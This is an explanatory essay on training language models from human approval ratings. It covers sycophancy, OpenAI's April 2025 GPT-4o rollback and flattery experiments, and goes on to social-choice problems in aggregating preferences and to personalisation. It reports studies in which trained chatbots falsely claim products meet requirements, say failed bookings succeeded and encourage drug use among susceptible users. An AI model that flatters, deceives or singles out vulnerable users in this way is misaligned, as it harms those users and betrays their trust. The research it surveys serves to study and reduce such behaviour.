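If a reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly, even on unfamiliar responses, a policy would have no prediction errors to exploit, so the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured would not occur. Training could still make responses worse for the people who use them, because raters judge a response when they read it, before its consequences occur.

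Reward models can predict approval very well on average. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one trained on the "love" reactions users gave to a chatbot's replies. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests. Predicting an average over many users is much easier than predicting one person's choice. The paper recommends checking the model's average score before each release, to block any version that users would like less. This check would not block a version that serves users worse if they liked it more.

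Many users act on advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had a 20-minute conversation with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But in another study the paper cites, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

### How the pleasing answer wins

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated a shop where a chatbot can see each product's specifications and the customer cannot. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. Response A says that one of its televisions is 8K, and response B says that none is. The researchers score the customer −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, depending on how close the price is to the lowest available.

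If 80% of customers prefer A when asked straight after the conversation, a perfect reward model scores A higher, and training can amplify that majority. If the policy starts out writing both responses equally often and β (the weight of the KL penalty) is 0.5, the odds of A become 4² = 16 to 1, so the policy writes A 94% of the time. If every customer does as the response suggests, the average consequence falls from −0.5 to −0.94.

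Liang and colleagues trace the problem to customers having to predict how advice will turn out when they rate it on the spot. The advice itself influences that prediction, so the rating reflects both the benefit the response will bring and any excess optimism it creates. Training can raise the rating by increasing either, and it is easier for a model to make a false claim about a television than to find a suitable one.

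### Error, ignorance and conflict

Approval and benefit can come apart because the rater makes a mistake, lacks information, or wants different things now and later.

A rater makes an error when they overlook a problem they could have seen, for example by approving a household budget whose figures don't add up. More time or a more careful rater would prevent this.

Bad ratings are harder to fix when the user lacks the information to judge an answer. In a task from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot tries to book a ticket and its booking tool fails, but the user can't see the failure. However careful the user is, "your flight is booked" will look like a good answer until they get to the airport.

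In a conflict, the rater knows all the relevant facts but would judge the response differently later. For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking might ask a chatbot late at night whether one cigarette matters. They would be pleased if it gave them permission, but the next morning they would wish it had refused. Neither judgement is mistaken, and more information wouldn't reconcile them, so the developer has to decide which one counts. The later judgement shouldn't always take priority. Someone who wants comfort on the night of a funeral benefits from receiving it then.

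Ratings from real conversations show traces of these differences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but still above average when beliefs had been. A plausible explanation is that people who act on bad advice sometimes regret it before the conversation ends and rate it accordingly, whereas people who have come to believe something false don't know it, so their ratings would rarely reflect the harm.

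### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them when an honest answer would serve them better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

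OpenAI trains its models on many rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

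That can happen if, to use invented numbers, the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4. With any one change, the answer still loses 0.6 points, so training discourages flattery, but with all three it gains 0.2 points and training encourages flattery. OpenAI didn't publish the signals' weights and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown.

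OpenAI's usual tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, a concern that was vague but independent of the user ratings. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence that had just gone into training.

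Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with deception or personality, even when user trials look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Most of the other changes improve the checks on a finished model but don't change the reward.

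### How people rate flattery

Several experiments have since measured how much people like flattery and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another did so less often. People who talked to the flattering version rated its responses 9% higher in quality. They also gave 25% higher ratings of how far they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Nobody could check who had been in the right, so some of these people may have had good reason not to apologise. A companion experiment with 804 people avoided this problem by using written scenarios in which Reddit readers had judged the person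 to be in the wrong. Quality ratings were again 9% higher with flattery, and willingness to make amends was 28% lower.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of it. People found the flattering version consistently more helpful and felt better after talking to it. But those who used it were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral version, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

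In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and pick one to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This looks more like conflict than error, since many of them seem to have known that they weren't choosing the best advice.

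*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found that people gave a candid model lower ratings. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be candid, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, or gave it no special instructions (the default). In a test that kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer, the candid version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the strongly flattering version 9%. In a study where 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, they rated the candid version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly flattering one 4.47. For satisfaction, the candid version got 3.76 and the default 4.41. The candid instructions may also have changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people used one of the versions for feedback on emails they had written,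 and the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ between versions.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and it improved accuracy on questions that had a right answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people apart. A more flattering version of the chatbot brought people together less, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

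These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with flattery up to about the level of ordinary chatbots and then levels off or falls. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering chatbots with versions designed to be less flattering than usual, and people preferred the flattering ones. Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann, also tested more flattery than usual, and found no gain in approval or a small loss. Training on approval would then produce a stable level of flattery, probably higher than is good for people in a quarrel. The GPT-4o trial fits this account less well, because users apparently liked the more flattering version, though they might have tired of it.

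The comparisons that developers collect show a similar but weaker tilt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest gaps were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A model trained on these data therefore wouldn't learn to flatter in every case, but training can still amplify a small tilt, as it can any majority preference.

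### Training on users' own feedback

Paid raters usually judge responses to someone else's prompt, so the policy learns nothing about the rater. When users rate their own conversations, a policy can learn what pleases different kinds of user. To test the possible effects, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models simulated the users and, in some tasks, the users' later decisions.

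In one set of conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the model encouraged the harmful act. The model learned to encourage that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

The arithmetic of the reward explains why. Count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and suppose that the 2% of users who are susceptible always approve of encouragement and disapprove of sound advice, while the other 98% do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice earns 1. The improvement of 0.04 would be hard to notice in an average, but every conversation with a susceptible user pushes the policy towards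 encouraging such users.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

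The experiment involved no real users, and the descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible, although the result held without that hint. It shows that this kind of training can single out vulnerable people, but not how often it would do so in practice. Giving the reward model information about who is asking is an attractive way to handle disagreement between users because it helps a policy serve minority tastes, but it also helps the policy find the people whose approval is easiest to win.

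### Rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to delay the rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the conversation knowing the outcome. The researchers trained one model on immediate ratings and another on ratings made in hindsight. They used a language model for both sets of training ratings, but tested the two trained models on 200 people.

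| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings showed no meaningful difference between the two models. But people who used the first model ended up slightly worse off than if they had bought nothing, and well over half of them regretted their decision.

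The method can help even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate. The most important requirement is that they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Falsely promising 8K resolution then doesn't raise the reward, because the simulated television arrives without it. But the simulator's mistakes can distort the reward. If it wrongly treats bromide as a safe substitute for salt, it will simulate a healthy user, and the evaluator will approve of the chatbot's advice to use bromide.

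The shop was also an easy case, since the outcome depended on a few facts that the experimenters had written down. A decision to change career has no such list of facts, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. A single outcome can also mislead, because good advice sometimes turns out badly by chance, although this averages out over many cases.

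Developers can avoid simulation by asking real users again later, roughly as OpenAI plans to do by weighting long-term satisfaction. Users can then report the missing plane ticket or the unsuitable television, but not harm they never connect with the chatbot. For three weeks, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept rating the flattering version as more helpful while they were less satisfied with the people around them.

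### Expert judgements alongside ordinary ones

In medicine or law, an expert can often tell from reading an answer whether it will help, while a lay rater would find out only from the outcome. Experts are expensive, so a developer may have a few expert judgements and many lay ones. Simply pooling them achieves little. If 60% of 100,000 lay judgements favour answer A and 90% of 1,000 expert judgements favour answer B, 59.5% of the combined judgements still favour A.

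Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, prove that a developer can do much better by using cheap raters and experts in turn, if the cheap raters resemble the experts in the right way. In their example, the cheap raters are student doctors. Two patients in their twenties report morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a test because a headache after lying down can be serious. The student chooses the wrong treatment but correctly groups the two patients together.

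The developer first trains a policy on the students' plentiful judgements, which teaches it how to group patients and how to write medical advice. A small additional component, trained on the experts' judgements, then corrects the advice for each group. It needs far fewer examples than a whole policy would. The proof requires four conditions:

1. The students and the experts group cases in the same way.
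2. Every response pattern the experts use for some case is one the students use for some case, even if they match them up wrongly.
3. A fairly short list of numbers can describe the range of possible advice.
4. Where the students treat two cases similarly, the experts don't treat them very differently.

Lay raters may well fail the first condition. If they see no difference between a morning headache and an evening one, a policy trained on their judgements will put both in the same group, and a correction that works group by group can't separate them. Zhu and colleagues say they would not expect crowd workers without medical training to meet this condition. The method therefore works best with raters who know something about the subject.

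Experts also judge a response when they read it, before its consequences occur. They predict those consequences better than lay people do, but may miss a harm that their profession hasn't yet recognised. Their knowledge is less useful when present pleasure conflicts with later wellbeing. A doctor can tell a smoker what a cigarette does to the lungs, but has no special authority on how much the pleasure of smoking it is worth. It is also unclear who would count as an expert on a quarrel between friends.

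### Measured outcomes as the reward

When results come quickly, developers can measure them instead of using ratings. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online tutoring system that learns which kind of help to give when a student gets a question wrong. Its reward is a weighted sum of whether the student succeeds on a second attempt and how well they do in the whole practice session. The reward does not include whether the student liked the hint.

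The second ingredient is important because a hint that gives away the answer would score very well if only second attempts counted. Even so, the session ends before anyone can observe whether the student remembers the material a month later.

Personal advice is much harder to score by its results than tutoring, where a great many students answer similar questions and the results arrive within minutes. A study needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them, at the usual 5% significance level. Ibrahim and colleagues found that social satisfaction fell by about 0.2 standard deviations after 12 conversations, and detecting an effect of that size takes roughly 390 people per group. If one conversation has a twelfth of the effect, the requirement grows by a factor of 12² = 144, to about 56,000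 people per group. A developer could compare two finished models by what happens to their users over several weeks, but could hardly score each response that way during training.

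## One score for people who disagree

People benefit from different things, so their ratings would differ even if each rating matched how much a response benefited the rater. A developer who wants a single score has to combine these differing preferences, which researchers call aggregation. A standard reward model does this without anyone choosing a method, because it fits one function to everyone's comparisons at once.

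Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from getting response A instead of response B, and the other 40% lose 3. If everyone votes for the response that benefits them more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the fitted scores favour it by 0.41. But the average effect of giving people A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The reward model fits the votes perfectly, yet a policy trained on it leaves people worse off on average than one that always writes B. Training can also turn the 60% majority into a policy that almost always writes A.

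Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the votes would still split 60 to 40 even if the majority gained 3 and the minority lost 1, for an average effect of +1.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that for any method that learns only from comparisons, even unlimited ones, there is some population for which its ranking differs from the ranking by average benefit.

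### What hesitation reveals

People don't always vote for their favourite. If they vote less consistently when less is at stake, their votes contain some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose a person who gains g from A votes for it with probability σ(s × g), where σ is the logistic function and s measures how decisively people vote. The votes in the first example are then as follows.

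| Decisiveness s | Votes for A | Fitted score gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | −0.22 |
| 1 | 46% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 53% | +0.12 |
| Always vote for favourite | 60% | +0.41 |

With s = 1, members of the majority vote for A only 73% of the time, while members of the minority vote for B 95% of the time, so B wins. As people become more decisive, the votes stop reflecting the difference in how strongly the two groups feel, and the larger group wins.

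This information is unreliable because people vote consistently for other reasons too. Someone with a firm but trivial dislike of bullet points votes as consistently as someone who badly needs a clear warning about chest pain.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater was following. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

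They also worked out which ranking the fitted scores produce. The Borda count of a response is the share of comparisons it wins against the other responses, averaged over all of them. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in exactly this order. The reason is short. At the best fit, each response must win as often in the model's predictions as it does in the data, since otherwise a small change to its score would reduce the loss:

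average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a, and the left-hand side rises with a's score, so a higher count means a higher score. The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly, and a reward function flexible enough to give any response any score.

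Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average benefit when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. This assumption describes careless raters fairly well, but not the Pell Grant example, where the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of content.

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 for the first. If the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, and the other two share the rest equally, the fitted scores rank the second response first. At 4%, they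 rank the first response first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Shirali and colleagues examined how often this matters by estimating people's preferences among the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 20% of the questions, some change in the mix of comparisons would reorder the options, and in 9% it would change which came first.

The Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people value highly. Suppose one third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the last third value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But when users choose between two summaries at a time, the medium one beats each of the others by two to one. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion",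 but it isn't obviously a mistake, because the medium summary gives everyone something, while a long one gives two thirds of users nothing.

Raters also have a reason to vote dishonestly under a Borda count. Someone who wants A to come first and sees B as its main rival can lower B's score by voting against it, even when they prefer B to the alternative.

### Three groups and a cycle

Some patterns of disagreement have no fitting score at all. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses like this:

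- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a case with the same majorities. To match a two-thirds majority, two scores must differ by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08. But they always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

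*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a score can order every pair of responses as the majority does exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so checking for three-response cycles is enough. A score that also matches the exact vote shares may not exist even when there is no cycle.

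A single cycle among thousands of responses rules out a perfect score but does little damage. In the example above, the best fit is a three-way tie, which is reasonable because no response is clearly better than the others for the population as a whole. The drawback is that the tie doesn't reflect the clear preference that two thirds of the people had in each comparison.

Dong and colleagues also argue that representing responses in more detail can make a reward model worse, because the model can then distinguish between responses that form cycles. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But a more detailed reward model can always ignore the extra distinctions, so with unlimited data and perfect training its best fit can't be worse. The intermediate optimum probably results from limited data or imperfect fitting.

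### When a score reverses a unanimous preference

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, judges voting rules by conditions called axioms. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate two of these axioms when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. The first, Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

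A small version of their construction shows how. Describe each response by its length and accuracy. P is (2, 1), Q is (1, 1) and R is (0, 0). A fourth response, R′, is slightly shorter than R and more accurate by half that amount. A 60% majority values each unit of length at 1 and each unit of accuracy at 4, so it ranks them P, Q, R′, R. The other 40% only want brevity, so they rank them R′, R, Q, P. The groups agree only that R′ is better than R.

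If the difference between R and R′ is small enough, the best linear fit gives length a weight of about 0.2 and accuracy about 0.1. R′ then loses four times as much for being shorter as it gains for being more accurate, so it scores below R. The disputed comparisons determine the weights because they involve large differences, while the one comparison on which everyone agrees involves too small a difference to change them.

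The harm in this example is tiny, because R and R′ are almost identical. The result also depends on the restriction to weighted sums. The mistake couldn't happen if the function could give any response any score and every pair were compared equally often, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count.

Real reward models lie between these extremes. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its parameters. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. The construction therefore needs larger and more contrived sets of responses as the reward becomes more flexible. None of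 these theorems covers a deep network that learns its own features.

Developers can also reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to compare. Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards when the pairs differ equally in every direction and by the same amount, though majority consistency can still fail. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalise the linear score for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset that recorded who made each choice, this cut violations by 16% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry fit. They also point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it does not change the result.

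### How much benefit aggregation can lose

Violating an axiom may reduce people's benefit very little. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss directly. They put each person's benefit from a response on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the best possible average benefit by the average a training method achieves. A method's distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population.

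A simple case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose people vote between A and B with decisiveness s = 5, which means that someone with the largest possible stake picks their favourite 99% of the time. 10% of people get a benefit of 1 from B and nothing from A, while the other 90% get 0.045 from A and nothing from B. A wins 50.1% of the votes and gets the higher score. But its average benefit is 0.9 × 0.045 ≈ 0.04, compared with 0.1 for B, so choosing A loses about 60% of the benefit B would have given.

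When each person supplies only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. No method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. Part of the loss therefore comes from the votes themselves, and a better algorithm cannot recover it.

The distortion still depends on the algorithm. For reward modelling, it is at least roughly s when there is no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. If the KL divergence from that starting point is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are sampled in a correlated way. The distortion of Nash learning from human feedback stays close to s/2 in all these settings. This method doesn't use a single score, but looks for a policy that no other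 permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head votes. For the three-group cycle, that policy writes each response a third of the time.

These guarantees describe the worst case, and a typical population could lose much less. Shirali and colleagues used a public dataset to simulate three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on their mixed, anonymous choices still ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward. Preferences about length are much simpler than real disagreements, but the result suggests that ordinary aggregation can work fairly well when people differ along one dimension.

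### Why Arrow's theorem applies only by analogy

Critics of reward models often cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet three conditions at once: it respects unanimous preferences, no single person's ranking always wins, and its order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

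Gârbacea uses the theorem as motivation and acknowledges that its formal conditions "do not transfer directly". Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine complete rankings into a single ranking, whereas a reward model learns from noisy choices between a few pairs, produces scores whose differences affect training, and has to score responses nobody has compared. The theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, while a developer needs one that works for the people who use the product.

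Arrow showed that no rule is satisfactory for all populations, but a particular population may still have a score that orders every pair as its majority does. Such a score exists exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

The analogy is still useful. A Bradley–Terry fit breaks Arrow's third condition, as the example with the third response at 2% and 4% shows, and anyone who replaces Bradley–Terry with another rule should expect to give up something else. Gârbacea is right, more broadly, that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral about values. That is a reason to choose the rule deliberately, but it doesn't show that every rule serves people badly.

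### How reward models handle subjective prompts

When people are divided over two responses, a reward model that predicts their preferences should give probabilities near 50%. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, December 2024) tested this on 150 pairs of responses with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with one right answer, but 0.57 on prompts with several, such as a question about the best season. The average error was 16 percentage points on prompts with one right answer and 26 on the others.

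As an example of the problem, the researchers describe a reward model that assigns an 85% probability to people preferring autumn to summer. Their measurements are consistent with this kind of overconfidence but don't establish it, because an average error doesn't show whether predictions were too extreme or simply wrong. The measurements also rely on three people's guesses about what others would like, which is a rough standard. The researchers also had a language model estimate how contested each training pair was, and trained the reward model to separate the responses more widely where agreement was high. With this training, the correlation on prompts with several right answers rose modestly, to 0.63.

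*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests something slightly different with a much larger benchmark. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. All four responses are meant to be good, but only one suits each prompt. In one task, a prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which calls for a terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop, which calls for a longer, more casual one.

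Among 24 reward models, the best picked the right response out of four 49.3% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. In head-to-head comparisons, the best score was 70%. The leader on RewardBench 2 was a Skywork model with an average of 84%, and a model from the same series came within a fraction of a point of first place on this test. Rephrasing the prompt also changed many of the rankings. That second Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings only 58% of the time, and the large language model with the top score did so 16% of the time.

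Each RMGAP prompt makes clear what the user wants, so RMGAP tests whether a reward model can use that information and doesn't measure aggregation. That ability matters for any plan to fix aggregation by telling the reward model more about the user. The data are synthetic and in English, and some of the "right" answers may be debatable, but a score near 50% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

### Making the reward depend on the person

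The main solution proposed is to replace r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u describes the user. In the opening example, a developer who knew each person's group could give A to the 60% who benefit from it and B to the rest. The average gain over giving everyone B would be 0.6, whereas giving everyone A would lose 0.6. The cycle also disappears because each group's own ranking is consistent.

A personal score also removes the need to compare one person's rewards with another's, because a developer only needs to know what a person prefers to pick the best response for them. To average people's rewards, the developer has to decide whether one person's loss of 3 outweighs another person's gain of 1, and votes are poor evidence about that.

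The approaches differ in how much they need to know about the user.

**Distributional models** need no information about individuals. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's single score with a distribution of scores, for example a bell curve with its own mean and spread. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which raters followed two sets of instructions, without telling the model which set applied to each comparison. The method detected the hidden disagreement. The response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on helpfulness and 77% for one trained only on harmlessness, but 53% for one trained on both.

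They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers). A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25% of cases. When they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its scores, a distributional model did so in 13% of cases, but it was two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. This caution makes sense for harm, but in matters of taste it would favour bland responses that nobody dislikes, and it still gives everyone the same answer.

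**Latent-user models** infer a short list of numbers describing each person from their earlier choices and feed it to the reward model along with the prompt and response. People with similar tastes get similar numbers, so a new user benefits from what the model has learned about others.

**Prototype models** are simpler. They learn a few typical reward functions and treat each person as a mixture of them, so that with two prototypes

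r(x, y, u) = w × r₁(x, y) + (1 − w) × r₂(x, y),

and the only thing to learn about a new user is w.

We can learn a lot about a user from one comparison if there are only a few types of people. In the opening example, suppose a prototype model has already learned the two groups' preferences, every user belongs entirely to one group, and people vote with s = 1. If a new user chooses A over B, the probability that they belong to the majority rises from 60% to 96%. If they choose B, it falls to 30%. Giving users whichever response they chose yields an average gain of 0.6 × 0.73 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.047 × 3 = 0.38, almost two thirds of the 0.6 available with perfect knowledge.

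To learn the groups, the developer has to record which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that the developer can't recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but can approximate it better by linking even pairs of choices made by the same person.

With one rater of each type judging every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly. Suppose a panel contains three people who gain 1 from A and two who lose 3. The odds that a unanimous panel chooses A rather than B are e^(1+1+1−3−3) = e^(−3), or about 1 to 20, so unanimous panels clearly favor B. But only about 2% of panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method that fits the policy directly to such data and reliably finds the right answer must discard the split votes. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids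 that waste but requires training and storing several models.

On simulated users, the unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The model matches the average more closely, but it still doesn't give each user their own answer.

### Should models learn personal preferences?

Gârbacea argues that developers should stop training on averaged preferences and adapt models to individuals. She thinks this would serve users with minority tastes much better without making anyone else worse off. She cites gains of 15–30% for personalised language models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. These gains are useful but indirect evidence, because they concern language models' output and not whether a reward model predicts individual preferences.

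The claim that nobody loses holds only if the system identifies people correctly. In the example with one comparison per user, 27% of the majority happen to vote for B and then get it, although they would be better off with A, which a single score favouring A would have given them. These errors shrink as the system learns more about each person, so they are worst for new users.

The shortage of data per person is therefore a serious objection, but not a decisive one. Gârbacea replies that systems can learn from a few examples, choose informative questions and store small add-ons to a shared model. She cites software that serves thousands of such add-ons from one graphics processor. The number of examples needed depends on whether people fall into a small number of types. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a model that treated each combination as a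 separate type would need far more data than one that learned the ten preferences separately. Users can also say what they want in the prompt, which requires no stored data, but RMGAP suggests that reward models often miss such requests.

A second objection is that people need shared standards. If every user gets a model that behaves differently, it is harder to audit the system or treat people equally. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and level of detail could vary freely, personalization on value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone.

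This answers much of the objection, but the line between style and safety is hard to draw. Leaving out a caveat may be a matter of style in a film recommendation but of safety in advice about medication. Someone has to decide where the line falls for everyone, and people disagree about that too. Gârbacea suggests settling it by open deliberation that people can contest, which is itself a form of aggregation. Bounded personalisation therefore leaves fewer questions that need a common answer, but some remain.

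The strongest objection to personalisation is the risk of manipulation, because a system with information about its users can single out the susceptible ones, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations did. Gârbacea replies that pushing everyone towards majority preferences is also a form of manipulation. The comparison is weak, because a model that gives everyone the same bland answer isn't exploiting anyone's particular weakness.

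Her practical safeguards are more persuasive. Users could inspect, correct and delete their profiles, and testers could try to provoke harmful adaptation. The risk also depends on what the system adapts to. A system that adapts to a stated wish for shorter answers has little to exploit, whereas one trained on each user's approval is rewarded for finding that user's weak points. She presents no experiment showing that the safeguards work, so the case is much stronger for personalising style than for personalising advice on emotional or political questions.

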